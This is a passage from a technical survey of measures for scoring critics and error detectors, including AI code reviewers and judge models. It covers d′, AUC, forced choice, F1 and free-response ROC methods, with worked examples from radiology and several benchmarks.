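A single point on the ROC curve doesn't determine the area under it. If we assume only that the curve never gets steeper as the false-alarm rate rises, the area could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.84 for A and from 0.75 to 0.92 for B. These ranges overlap, so we can't conclude from the rates alone that B is better. A′ gives one value within each range, and d′ implies another by assuming equally wide normal curves. For yes/no verdicts, d′ seems the better choice because its assumptions are explicit and usually closer to real ROC curves. Brady and colleagues also recommend it as the default for such data, and advise researchers to report both rates and check whether other indices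 give the same ranking.

### AUC

The best way to reduce guesswork about the ROC curve is to measure more of it. Instead of a yes or no, each rater says how confident they are that a program is flawed. AUC is the area under the resulting curve, again 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. Suppose A and B give these ratings:

| Rating | A: flawed programs | A: clean programs | B: flawed programs | B: clean programs |
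|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely flawed | 43 | 10 | 30 | 2 |
| Probably flawed | 37 | 30 | 30 | 8 |
| Probably fine | 16 | 35 | 34 | 40 |
| Surely fine | 4 | 25 | 6 | 50 |

If only "surely flawed" counts as a flag, A has a hit rate of 0.43 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. Counting "probably flawed" too gives the original rates of 0.80 and 0.40, and adding "probably fine" gives 0.96 and 0.75. Each cutoff gives one point on A's ROC curve. Joining these points with straight lines from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives an area under the curve of 0.76 for A. The same method gives 0.83 for B.

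Straight lines cut off the bulges between points, so with only four ratings these areas are slightly too small. Fitting a smooth curve based on two normal distributions gives about 0.78 and 0.86. When the distributions are equally wide, the area is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ reverses z, turning a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it. If the ratings show unequal widths, researchers can fit a curve that allows for them. Macmillan and Creelman, following Swets, recommend the area under a fitted normal curve over A′.

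Ratings can reverse a conclusion drawn from yes/no answers. Brady and colleagues give an invented example, with numbers modelled on results from a real memory task, in which Tim and John each see 1,000 old pictures and 1,000 new ones. Tim calls 90 percent of the old pictures old, but also 50 percent of the new ones. John's rates are 80 and 15 percent, which give him the higher d′ (1.88 against 1.28) and the higher A′ (0.89 against 0.81). But if Tim had said "old" only when his memory was fairly strong, his rates would have been 85 and 10 percent, both better than John's. Tim's ROC curve lies above John's throughout, so both indices rank them in the wrong order.

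Ratings also reduce the need for corrections. As Hautus points out, a rater who uses the whole scale will rarely have a rate of 0 or 1 at every cutoff, and researchers can often merge neighbouring ratings to remove the extreme rates.

AUC depends only on the order of each rater's ratings, so it doesn't matter if one rater says "90 percent sure" where another says "60 percent sure". But a model that gives nearly every program the same confidence leaves most of the curve unmeasured. AUC also averages over all false-alarm rates, including those no company would accept. If two ROC curves cross, the rater with the larger area may catch fewer bugs at the false-alarm rate the company will accept. In that case, comparing hit rates at that false-alarm rate is better.

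### Forced choice

In a two-alternative forced-choice test, a rater sees one flawed program and one clean one and has to pick the flawed one. The rater's readiness to object doesn't affect the result, because even raters who would normally flag both programs or neither must pick exactly one.

The area theorem, which David Green published in 1964, connects this test to the ROC curve. The area under the curve equals the share of pairs that an unbiased rater gets right. If the rater's criterion equals the suspicion that one clean program arouses, the hit rate is the share of flawed programs that look more suspicious. That share is also the chance that the rater picks correctly when this clean program appears in a pair. Averaging this hit rate over all the clean programs gives both the share of correct choices and the average height of the ROC curve. Since the curve is one unit wide, its average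 height equals the area under it.

This argument holds whatever the shape of the suspicion curves. If they are normal and equally wide, A should pick correctly in 78 percent of pairs and B in 86 percent, and d′ equals √2 times the z-score of the proportion correct. The √2 is needed because each choice compares two uncertain impressions, and the difference between them varies more than either impression alone.

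Brady and colleagues simulated a forced-choice test for Tim and John. Tim chose correctly 87.8 percent of the time and John 78.9 percent, so the test ranked them correctly without any ratings. The area under Tim's ROC curve, with its points joined by straight lines, is also 87.8 percent, as the theorem predicts.

Any index of sensitivity measures how well a rater separates two kinds of item, whether by recognizing the faulty ones or the sound ones. One objection to forced choice is that a rater might pick the right program only because the other one is obviously fine. Brady and colleagues reply that this also applies to yes/no tests, where a low false-alarm rate comes from recognizing sound items.

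Pairing two versions of the same program would show the rater where the bug is, leaving them only to decide which version is right. Pairing different programs avoids this, as long as the flawed and clean programs are equally long and difficult overall. Raters may also favour whichever program comes first, so the order should be random.

Forced choice can't show how many correct programs a rater would reject in ordinary work, where raters don't know that exactly one of two programs is flawed. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers are too harsh needs a separate verdict on each program.

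### F1

F1 comes from information retrieval, where researchers test how well a search finds relevant documents. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either one is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}.$$

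With 100 flawed and 100 clean programs, A has 80 hits, 40 false alarms and 20 misses, so F1 is 160/220, or 0.73. B has 60 hits, 10 false alarms and 40 misses, so F1 is 120/170, or 0.71.

Now suppose that only 100 of 1,000 programs are flawed. A still has 80 hits and 20 misses but wrongly flags 360 of the 900 clean programs, so its F1 falls to 0.30. B wrongly flags 90 and scores 0.48. The ranking has reversed, although both raters' hit and false-alarm rates are the same as before. At those rates, A has the higher F1 when more than 44 percent of the programs are flawed, and B does when fewer are. The other three indices don't depend on the proportion of flawed programs, because they use rates calculated separately for flawed and clean programs.

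When most items are flawed, F1 also gives high scores to raters who flag everything. Such a rater scores 0.67 if half of the programs are flawed, close to B's 0.71, and outscores both A and B once more than two thirds are flawed.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta, where AI judges check other models' answers for safety violations. In a test set of 1,000 answers, 8.3 percent were violations. The first judge caught 76 percent of them and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the acceptable answers. The second caught 57 percent and wrongly flagged 8 percent. The second judge scores slightly higher on F1, 0.47 to 0.45, but the first scores higher on d′, 1.76 to 1.60.

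Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of H and 1 − F, which is 0.70 for Rater A and 0.75 for Rater B. It ranks raters in the same order as Youden's J, which is H − F. They recommend it because companies often use judges to compare how often two models misbehave. Suppose one model writes flawed programs 20 percent of the time and another 10 percent. Rater A would flag 48 and 44 percent of their programs, a gap of 4 points. Rater B would flag 20 and 15 percent, a gap of 5. Each measured gap is the true gap of 10 points multiplied by the rater's J, which is 0.40 for A and 0.50 for B.

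This is a good reason to prefer J to F1 for that purpose, but J doesn't separate sensitivity from the criterion. In another example from Collot and colleagues, a strict judge caught 20 percent of the violations and raised no false alarms on 800 acceptable answers, while a looser judge caught 25 percent and wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of acceptable answers. J is higher for the looser judge, 0.225 to 0.20, and Collot and colleagues call it the better one. With the log-linear correction, however, d′ is 2.39 for the strict judge and 1.28 for the looser one. Even if the strict judge's true false-alarm rate were as high as 0.4 percent, its d′ would still be about 1.8. The looser judge may be more useful at the current thresholds, but the strict judge would probably do better if someone could loosen its threshold.

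The case for F1 is strongest when critics can write as many claims as they like, because such reviews have no countable correct rejections and F1 doesn't need them. Precision is then the share of claims that are correct, and recall is the share of planted errors that the critic found. Critic Q, from the earlier comparison of false-alarm measures, found 90 of 100 planted bugs and made 40 false claims across 100 buggy and 100 clean programs, for an F1 of 0.78. With 900 clean programs and the same rate of false claims per program, Q's F1 would be 0.46. Researchers can therefore use F1 to compare critics that reviewed the same items, but shouldn't use it to compare scores from different studies. They also need to deal with unplanted flaws before calculating F1.

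### A different score with the same name

Some papers use "F1" for another quantity. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), models check step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. For each of 3,400 solutions, the model has to identify the earliest wrong step or conclude that every step is correct. The researchers calculate the share of flawed solutions in which the model identifies the right step, and the share of correct solutions that it accepts. Their "F1" is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies:

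$$\text{ProcessBench score} = \frac{2 H_{\text{step}} (1 - F)}{H_{\text{step}} + (1 - F)},$$

where H<sub>step</sub> counts a hit only if the model names the right step. Precision doesn't appear in the formula. If all of A's and B's hits were in the right place, they would score 0.69 and 0.72, whatever the mix of flawed and clean items. A model that found fault with every solution would score 0.

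This protection matters because the share of flawed solutions varies widely within the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, but experts found faulty steps in many solutions that reached the right answer. As a result, 52 percent of the solutions to grade-school problems are flawed, compared with 76 percent in the hardest set, Omni-MATH. If a study scored only whether a model objected, a model that rejected everything would have a standard F1 of 0.68 on the grade-school set and 0.86 on Omni-MATH.

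The name "F1" has caused confusion. *MPBench* (2025), a later benchmark, describes the ProcessBench score as "negative F1", which normally means an ordinary F1 with incorrect steps as the class to detect. Anyone comparing F1 scores from two error-detection papers should check the formulas first.

The ProcessBench score still depends on the criterion. If B's criterion were midway between two equally wide curves, both accuracies would be 78 percent, and the score would rise from 72 to 78 percent with no change in d′. Zheng and colleagues chose the score to balance excessive criticism against missed errors, and it rewards that balance. It is therefore a reasonable summary of a model's behavior, but not a pure measure of sensitivity.

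### Which index to use

The choice depends mainly on what the raters were asked to produce. The table omits A′ because it needs the same data as d′ and has no real advantage over it. Claims that also mark a location can be analyzed with the more specialized methods in the next section.

| Data | Suggested index | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdicts on single items | d′ with the log-linear correction, alongside both rates | Assumes normal, equally wide curves |
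| Confidence ratings on single items | AUC | Needs ratings spread across the scale, and can mislead if the ROC curves cross |
| Choices between a flawed and a clean item | Share correct, which estimates AUC | Gives no false-alarm rate or criterion |
| Open lists of claims | Precision and recall, with F1 as a summary | Comparable only between critics that reviewed the same items |

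## Scoring several located complaints at once: free-response ROC

AUC needs one confidence rating per item, but a critic that reviews a long document may make a dozen claims, each with its own location and confidence. Suppose a document has a wrong total on page 2 and a wrong date on page 7. One critic finds both errors. Another finds neither, but is 90 percent sure of a problem on page 5 that doesn't exist. If both critics rate the document 90 percent likely to be flawed, ordinary ROC analysis gives them the same credit. It also treats one false claim about a clean document the same as ten.

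Radiologists have the same problem, because a scan may show several tumours or none, and a surgeon needs to know where they are. A radiologist might miss a tumour in one lung and mark a harmless shadow in the other. If researchers score only the scan as a whole, the two mistakes look like a correct diagnosis. Dev Chakraborty (2013), in *A brief history of free response receiver operating characteristic paradigm data analysis*, credits Bunch and colleagues with pointing out such ambiguities in radiology.

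Researchers can still apply ordinary ROC analysis to such data by using only the highest-rated mark on each case, as *Low tube voltage CT for improved detection of pancreatic cancer* did in a study with simulated tumours. But ignoring locations makes real differences harder to detect. *Investigation of methods for analyzing location specific observer performance data* (2008) gives an example in which ROC analysis had a statistical power of 24 percent, compared with 41 percent for JAFROC, a method explained below that uses locations.

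Treating every line as a separate item doesn't work well either. As with the clean program of 40 lines and 400 symbols, the false-alarm rate would depend on how finely the researchers divided the text. The ROC curve may also be incomplete. *FLAG* (2023) describes a tool that looks for bugs by comparing each line of code with a language model's version of it. Some lines match the model's version exactly and can never count as hits or false alarms, so the curve stops short of the corner where the rater flags everything.

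### Marks, ratings and the acceptance radius

Free-response methods let raters make as many marks as they like, including none. Chakraborty recounts their history in the online textbook chapter *The FROC paradigm and visual search*. In 1961, Egan, Greenberg and Schulman had listeners press a button whenever they heard a brief tone in background noise. The listeners didn't know how many tones to expect. Miller introduced the free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve in 1969 to plot the results of such tests, and Bunch and colleagues applied it to radiology in 1977.

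Some radiology studies closely resemble planted-error studies. In *Effect of reconstruction methods and x-ray tube current–time product on nodule detection*, six radiologists and five radiographers examined scans of a model chest. Half of the images contained one to three simulated nodules and half contained none. The observers knew these proportions. They marked the location of anything suspicious and rated their confidence in each mark.

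Researchers then have to decide how close a mark must be to a real lesion to count. This maximum distance is called the acceptance radius. For a round lesion, Chakraborty suggests imagining two coins of the lesion's size, one centred on the lesion and the other on the mark. The mark counts if the coins touch, so a lesion 10 millimetres across has an acceptance radius of 10 millimetres. *Artificial intelligence software to detect small hepatic lesions on hepatobiliary-phase images* used a stricter rule. A mark had to be within three quarters of the lesion's diameter and no more than 3 millimetres away, so the same lesion would have an acceptance radius of 3 millimetres.

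Chakraborty advises against a rigid rule and recommends asking an independent radiologist about doubtful marks. In *Spatial localization accuracy of radiologists in free-response studies*, Chakraborty, Yoon and Mello-Thoms instead estimate the probability that a mark came from actually seeing the lesion, which removes the need for a fixed radius. They call their results preliminary because the dataset was small.

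Computer programs often mark the same lesion several times. Researchers usually count only the highest-rated of these marks, as in *Gravity Network for end-to-end small lesion detection* (2023).

### The FROC curve

The FROC curve uses two quantities, which researchers calculate at each confidence cut-off *t*. The lesion localization fraction (LLF) is the share of all lesions that the rater has correctly marked. The non-lesion localization fraction (NLF) is the average number of false marks per case. In the terms of a planted-error study,

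$$\text{LLF}(t) = \frac{\text{planted errors found with confidence} \ge t}{\text{all planted errors}},$$

$$\text{NLF}(t) = \frac{\text{false marks with confidence} \ge t}{\text{all items}}.$$

Despite its name, NLF isn't a fraction, and it has no upper limit.

Suppose a critic reviews 20 documents. Ten contain two planted errors each, and ten are clean. The critic labels every claim as high, medium or low confidence.

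| Claims counted | Planted errors found (of 20) | LLF | False marks on clean documents | Clean documents with a false mark (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence only | 8 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| High or medium | 13 | 0.65 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 16 | 0.80 | 18 | 8 |

NLF also includes false marks on flawed documents. If the critic makes as many of those as on clean ones, NLF is 0.1, 0.6 and 1.8 at the three cut-offs. The FROC curve starts at (0, 0), rises steeply to (0.1, 0.40), climbs more slowly to (0.6, 0.65) and is nearly flat as it approaches its end at (1.8, 0.80). Including the low-confidence claims catches three more errors but adds 24 false marks. A company that can tolerate about one false claim for every two documents would probably ignore the low-confidence claims.

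The curve is useful for this kind of decision, but the area under it is a poor score. In this example the area is 1.15, mostly because the critic made so many false marks. A perfect critic, which found all 20 errors and made no false marks, would have an area of 0 because its curve would be a vertical line.

In another chapter of the textbook, *Empirical plots from FROC data*, Chakraborty calculates the area under the FROC curve and the ordinary AUC for four radiologists who each used five imaging methods. The two measures were almost unrelated (R² = 0.03), and the slope was negative. Some researchers measure the area only up to a maximum number of false marks, such as ten per image in *Gravity Network*. Chakraborty objects that the limit is arbitrary and that the measure is undefined for anyone who never makes that many false marks.

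### The AFROC curve and its area

The alternative FROC (AFROC) curve keeps LLF on the vertical axis but puts the false-positive fraction (FPF) on the horizontal one:

$$\text{FPF}(t) = \frac{\text{clean items with at least one false mark of confidence} \ge t}{\text{all clean items}}.$$

FPF can't exceed 1, so the AFROC curve fits inside a square, as an ordinary ROC curve does. *TRUE-Colon* (2026), a study of software that looks for polyps during colonoscopies, gives this as the reason for using AFROC.

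For the example critic, the curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.1, 0.40), (0.4, 0.65) and (0.8, 0.80). A straight line then joins the last point to (1, 1). Adding up the areas of the four strips under the curve gives

$$\frac{0.1(0+0.40)}{2}+\frac{0.3(0.40+0.65)}{2}+\frac{0.4(0.65+0.80)}{2}+\frac{0.2(0.80+1)}{2}\approx 0.65.$$

This area is the probability that a randomly chosen planted error gets a higher rating than every mark on a randomly chosen clean document, with ties counting as half. The 20 errors and 10 clean documents make 200 pairs. The planted error is rated higher in 108 of them and ties in 43, which gives 129.5 out of 200, or 0.65 again. An unmarked error and an unmarked document tie, and the straight line to (1, 1) accounts for those ties.

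An ordinary AUC of 0.5 means guessing, but a critic that marks nothing gets an AFROC area of 0.5 because its whole curve is the diagonal. A critic that marks every clean document and finds no planted errors scores 0. Chakraborty defends this scoring by describing an expert who recognizes that every healthy scan is healthy but can't see some very faint lesions. That expert deserves some credit, but a program that never produces any output would also score 0.5.

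The AFROC area also depends on the rater's criterion. If the example critic left out its low-confidence claims, its area would rise from 0.65 to 0.67, although its ability to detect errors would be the same. Those claims added false marks to four more clean documents and correctly marked three of the seven remaining errors, but at least five correct marks were needed to raise the area. Researchers should therefore give all critics the same instructions about when to report a doubtful claim, or compare hit rates at a fixed FPF.

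Chakraborty's JAFROC method compares raters or methods by their AFROC area, which it calls the figure of merit. The J stands for jackknife, which estimates uncertainty by leaving out one case at a time and recalculating the area. In *Comparison of two-view versus single-view digital breast tomosynthesis and 2D-mammography*, six readers had figures of merit from 0.63 to 0.81 with the single-view method. The free software package *RJafroc* can analyse FROC data and estimate how many readers and cases a new study needs.

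Studies with few or no clean items can use a variant called AFROC1, in which FPF is the share of all items, flawed or clean, with at least one false mark. *Extracolonic Findings* used the corresponding version of JAFROC because its detection test had very few normal cases. Litvak's peer-review benchmark, in which every paper contained planted errors, could also use AFROC1 if the systems rated their confidence and experts checked the comments that matched no planted error.

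### At most one error per item

If each item has at most one planted error, researchers can use localization ROC (LROC). The rater gives each item a single confidence rating and marks the most suspicious place in it, even if nothing looks wrong. A hit requires both a rating above the cut-off and a mark in the right place. The horizontal axis of the LROC curve is the ordinary false-alarm rate.

In Lin and Gifford (2026), *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, four volunteers did this with simulated scans, half of which contained a lesion. An LROC curve can't rise above the share of lesions that the rater locates correctly. Someone who pointed to a random sentence in each 50-sentence document would find 2 percent of the errors, so the curve would end at a height of 0.02, not 1. Models tested on ProcessBench already have to identify the earliest wrong step in a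 solution. To draw an LROC curve, researchers would also need a confidence rating and a most suspicious step for solutions that the model considers correct.

Another option is to divide every item into fixed regions and ask the rater to rate each one. A report's sections would be natural regions, and a section without errors would count as a correct rejection if the rater didn't object to it. However, the rater could still get credit for objecting to the wrong sentence in a flawed section.

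### The 2025 unified inference method

Straight lines between the observed points don't show how uncertain an AFROC curve is. Sun, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, fit a smooth curve and calculate confidence intervals for the area under it and for the hit rate at a chosen FPF. They say no earlier FROC method could provide an interval for that hit rate.

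In the first stage of their model, the rater finds each lesion with probability *p* and makes a random number of false marks on each clean case. This number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, with mean λ. In the second stage, each mark gets a confidence score, drawn from one distribution for correct marks and another for false ones.

If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the false marks' scores, a clean case has on average λ(1 − *F*(*t*)) false marks above the cut-off. The Poisson distribution then gives

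$$\text{FPF}(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda(1-F(t))}.$$

The example critic made 0.1, 0.6 and 1.8 false marks per clean document at the three cut-offs. The formula predicts FPFs of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.83, close to the observed 0.10, 0.40 and 0.80. To find the hit rate at an FPF of 10 percent, we solve for the cut-off that allows 0.105 false marks per clean document, then multiply *p* by the share of correct marks that score above that cut-off.

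Sun and colleagues applied the method to software that detects lung lesions, using scans of 344 patients, 120 of whom had a total of 201 lesions. The AFROC area was 0.896, with a 95 percent interval from 0.865 to 0.926. But the software made 0.78 false marks per patient with lesions and 0.27 per patient without. The AFROC area leaves out false marks on patients with lesions, so the researchers recommend considering both numbers. A critic could likewise make few false claims about clean documents but many about flawed ones.

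The method assumes that marks on the same case are independent, which Sun and colleagues consider more plausible for software than for people. In simulations where confidence scores on the same case were mildly correlated, the 95 percent intervals for the area still contained the true value about 94 to 95 percent of the time. But some critics could violate the assumption much more severely. Critic P, from the earlier comparison of false-alarm measures, made 30 false claims about 100 clean programs, all about the same five. The formula would predict an FPF of 26 percent from its average of 0.3 false claims per program, but the actual FPF is 5 percent.

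### Applying the method to critiques

Nobody appears to have published a FROC or AFROC analysis of critiques of text or code, so using one there is a proposal. The mathematics doesn't depend on images, and *Collaborative non-parametric two-sample testing* (2024), for example, uses AFROC curves to evaluate tests that identify which nodes of a network differ between two sets of data.

| Radiology | Critique of text or code |
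|---|---|
| Mark on a scan | Claim |
| Position of the mark | Quoted passage or line number |
| Confidence rating | The critic's stated confidence in the claim |
| Lesion | Planted error |
| Acceptance radius | Rule for matching claims to the answer key |
| Lesion weight | Severity of the planted error |

Several studies already ask models to mark passages. In *FLAWS* (2025), models locate errors in scientific papers by returning excerpts, and the researchers match these to the answer key by counting word changes or by asking a judge model. *ToolHACE* (2026) requires an overlap of at least 0.75 between the marked passage and the one in the answer key, where overlap is the length of text they share divided by the total length they cover. If the planted error is an eight-word phrase and the critic quotes the twelve-word sentence around it, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67, so the critic would get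 both a miss and a false mark even though it found the right sentence.

*HalluPeer* (2026) reports two scores, one that requires exactly the same passage and another that requires only one shared token (a word or part of a word). The looser rule would accept the twelve-word sentence, but it would also accept a quotation of the whole page. For critiques, it seems better to accept any reasonably short passage that includes part of the error and then check the explanation.

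These studies summarize their results with F1 or a hit rate instead of a curve. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) treats every passage that a model flags in a clean sample as a false alarm, so it collects all the data an AFROC analysis needs except a confidence rating for each flagged passage.

Limiting the number of claims gives something close to one point on a FROC curve. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests code reviewers on 1,800 tasks and counts the bugs they catch in their top five comments. The best reviewer caught 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had found before merging the code and 64.2 percent of those found later. Zhang and Abernethy similarly report a hit rate for a given number of allowed problems. But neither hit rate shows how many false claims the critic made. A top-five rule also lets through five weak comments on a clean program,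 where a confidence cut-off might let through none.

As with AUC, only the order of the confidence ratings matters, but a rating has to mean the same thing in every document. If a critic always rates its best claim "high", even when it has found nothing convincing, many clean documents will have a high-confidence false mark.

The weighted AFROC curve can account for severity. Researchers assign each error a weight, with the weights in each document adding up to 1. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of AI errors in interpreting chest X-rays, rates severity from 1 to 3. If a document has one error of severity 3 and one of severity 1, their weights could be 0.75 and 0.25. With ten flawed documents, finding the serious error would raise the curve by 0.075 and finding the minor one by 0.025. Without weights, each would raise it by 0.05.

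Weighting can change the result considerably. In a small invented dataset, Chakraborty gets an area of 0.85 without weights and 0.74 with them. Weighting also stops documents with many errors from dominating the score. But because every document's weights add up to 1, a document with two trivial errors counts as much as one with two disastrous ones. Researchers who care about that difference should report the two kinds of document separately.

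### Where the method breaks down

Omissions have no passage to quote. If critics can attach a claim to the whole document instead, even a vague complaint that "important limitations are missing" automatically counts as correctly located. It is probably best to leave omissions out of the curve and report their hit rate separately.

Other errors have more than one location. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted contradictions in scientific papers. One altered abstract claims a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results still report 2.25. A critic could reasonably quote either number, so the answer key should accept both.

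Errors that cause later errors are harder to score. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* also asks models to find the earliest wrong step in a record of an AI agent's actions. A critic that marks a later step that went wrong as a result has still found a real error, so counting its claim as a false mark would be unfair. Researchers could leave such claims out of both axes, or give partial credit if finding the later error would lead someone to the first one.

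Without confidence ratings, the curve has only one observed point. If the example critic made the same claims but didn't rate them, its curve would run from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.80) to (1, 1), and the area would fall from 0.65 to 0.50, the same as for a critic that makes no claims. Labeling every claim "high" would have the same effect. In such cases, the hit rate, the share of clean documents with a false mark and the number of false marks per document are more informative than the area.

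Unplanted flaws in clean documents distort the area more than they distort a simple count of false claims, because FPF depends on each document's highest-rated mark. Suppose experts confirm that the example critic's only high-confidence mark on a clean document describes a real error. Removing that document from the clean set raises the area from 0.65 to 0.70.

The AFROC area leaves out unmatched claims about flawed documents, so unplanted flaws in those documents don't affect it. Experts therefore need to check only the claims about clean documents. AFROC1 counts unmatched claims about both kinds of document, so experts have to check them all. For example, if a reviewer found an unlabelled defect in the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, the claim would count as a false mark under AFROC1 unless someone checked it.

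## Critique length, claim count and the trade-off with invented problems

A critic that makes more claims will usually catch more planted errors, even if it is no better at recognizing them. McAleese and colleagues saw this throughout the CriticGPT project. The chance of catching a given bug rose with the number of claims in a critique, and so did the chance of a nitpick or an invented problem. Models that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones.

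This complicates one of the project's main results, that AI critics caught many more planted bugs than paid contractors did. The contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program but made fewer comments when they worked without an AI critique. The researchers name shorter reviews as the largest reason for the contractors' lower catch rate, ahead of gaps in knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. Part of the gap between the AI critics and the contractors may therefore come from a difference in how much they wrote.

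### CriticGPT's search procedure

On bugs that contractors had found in real ChatGPT answers, reinforcement learning left CriticGPT's critiques with fewer spurious claims than ChatGPT's, but they could also be less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues used a procedure they call Force Sampling Beam Search to get longer critiques without retraining the model. The procedure relies on each complaint in a critique beginning with a quoted passage from the program. It also needs a reward model, a separate model trained to predict how contractors would rate each critique overall.

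1. Start an empty critique with the marker that opens a quotation, so that the critic has to quote something and comment on it. Sample four different continuations.
2. Score all four with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the end-of-text marker from each of the two, along with the last paragraph if it contains no quotation. Add the opening marker again, which forces another complaint, and sample four continuations of each.
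4. Repeat the scoring and sampling until there have been four rounds.
5. Choose the final critique from all the critiques sampled in any round.

The first round produces 4 critiques and each later round produces 2 × 4 = 8, which makes 28 in total. The final choice is the critique with the highest value of

$$\text{reward score} + b \times \text{number of quoted passages},$$

where b is a length bonus. Suppose the best critique with two quotations has a reward score of 1.0, the best with four has 0.7, and the best with five has 0.2. Without a bonus, the procedure picks the one with two quotations. With a b of 0.2 the totals are 1.4, 1.5 and 1.2, so it picks the one with four. With a b of 0.6 it picks the one with five.

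The procedure can't return an empty critique because even the first round forces a quotation. On a clean program it would have to quote something and comment on it, so its false-alarm rate would be close to 100 percent in a study that counted any comment as an objection. The length bonus controls how many complaints a critique contains, but a separate rule would be needed for determining whether there should be any.

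### The trade-off curve

McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the bonus, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages. For each version, they plotted how often contractors rated it more comprehensive than its rivals against how often contractors rated it freer of nitpicks and invented problems. Longer critiques were more comprehensive but had more spurious claims.

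The curve loosely resembles an ROC curve, with the length bonus acting as the criterion, but its axes show contractors' relative ratings rather than hit and false-alarm rates. It still distinguishes changing the bonus, which moves a critic along its curve, from improving the critic, which produces a better curve. A catch rate would combine the two. When the researchers compared CriticGPT, before any search, with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, CriticGPT had both higher precision and higher recall. When they applied the search to ChatGPT, its critiques became more comprehensive, averaging four to seven quotations, but never reached high precision.

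The researchers did not know which point on the curve would be best for training. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings at each point, train a model on each set and compare the results, which was too expensive. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, mentions one drawback of allowing too many invented problems, which is that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing one.

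OpenAI later settled on different balances for different uses. In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the company's researchers describe the code reviewer in its Codex product. They accepted a modest loss of recall for the sake of precision, because developers ignore a noisy reviewer. For the automated checks that score a model's code during training, they accept more false alarms in order to catch more mistakes. They recommend showing a developer the findings that maximize

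$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F,$$

where p is the probability that the finding is correct, S is what a correct finding saves, V is the cost of checking it and F is the damage from a false alarm. A claim is worth showing if this is above zero, which means that p must exceed (V + F)/(S + F). If a correct finding saves an hour, checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm does 10 minutes' worth of damage, the threshold is 15/70, or 21 percent. If it saves only 20 minutes, the threshold is 50 percent. So the best length depends on how quickly the critic's claims become less reliable as it adds more of them.

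### Prompts that raise hits and false alarms together

The trade-off persists in newer systems. *CR-Bench* (2026) describes code reviewers as either precise but prone to missing serious faults, or thorough but noisy. The trade-off also appears in tasks where the model gives only one verdict, so length plays no part.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested fourteen model configurations on whether a cited legal case supported the claim attached to it. The hardest errors changed only the page number, so the citation still led to the right case but to a page that usually didn't support the claim. With the standard prompt, the models caught 37 to 61 percent of these errors in court opinions. They missed many of the others because they accepted a page that was merely on the same topic. A stricter prompt required the models to check whether quoted words appeared on the page and whether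 that page supported the specific claim. Every model then caught more of the errors but also rejected more valid citations.

Verma concludes that the prompt made models "more skeptical overall, not more selective". Computing d′ and c from the published rates before and after the change tests this conclusion. The table shows four of the fourteen configurations on court opinions.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations rejected | d′ | c |
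|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% → 66.2% | 11.2% → 22.7% | 0.92 → 1.17 | 0.76 → 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% | 1.39 → 1.67 | 1.04 → 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.9% → 57.6% | 12.8% → 18.8% | 1.08 → 1.08 | 0.59 → 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% | 1.41 → 1.12 | 0.47 → −0.21 |

Across all fourteen, the average c fell from 0.53 to 0.14, while the average d′ rose from 1.10 to 1.22. On legal briefs, the average d′ rose from 1.42 to 1.71. The conclusion is mostly right but slightly too pessimistic, because although the main effect was a looser criterion, most models also became somewhat better at telling wrong pages from right ones. The size of that gain is uncertain because the planted page errors all involve citations with page numbers, while the false-positive rate covers valid citations in general.

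When GPT-5.4 reasoned at length before answering, the share of wrong pages in court opinions that it caught rose from 48.5 to 59.8 percent, and the share of valid citations it rejected fell from 15.6 to 13.1 percent. Its d′ rose from 0.97 to 1.37. The stricter prompt raised the catch rate more, to 66.3 percent, but it also raised the share of valid citations rejected to 22.6 percent, for a d′ of 1.17. Ranking the two by catch rate alone would therefore put the stricter prompt first, despite its lower d′.

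### How many catches could be luck

A critic can raise its hit rate just by making more claims, even if it chooses them at random. Suppose a program has M places where an error could be, one of which contains a planted error, and the critic makes claims about k different places chosen at random. Its chance of finding the error is k/M. With 20 places, two claims give a 10 percent chance and five give 25 percent. If there are several planted errors, the critic would catch k/M of them on average.

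To correct for guessing, suppose the critic recognizes the error with probability s and otherwise places all its claims at random. The hit rate is then

$$H = s + (1-s)\frac{k}{M}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{H - k/M}{1 - k/M}.$$

Suppose one critic makes five claims per program and catches 40 percent of the errors, while another makes two claims and catches 30 percent. If each program has 20 places where an error could be, the catch rates corrected for guessing are 20 and 22 percent, so the second critic scores slightly higher despite catching fewer errors.

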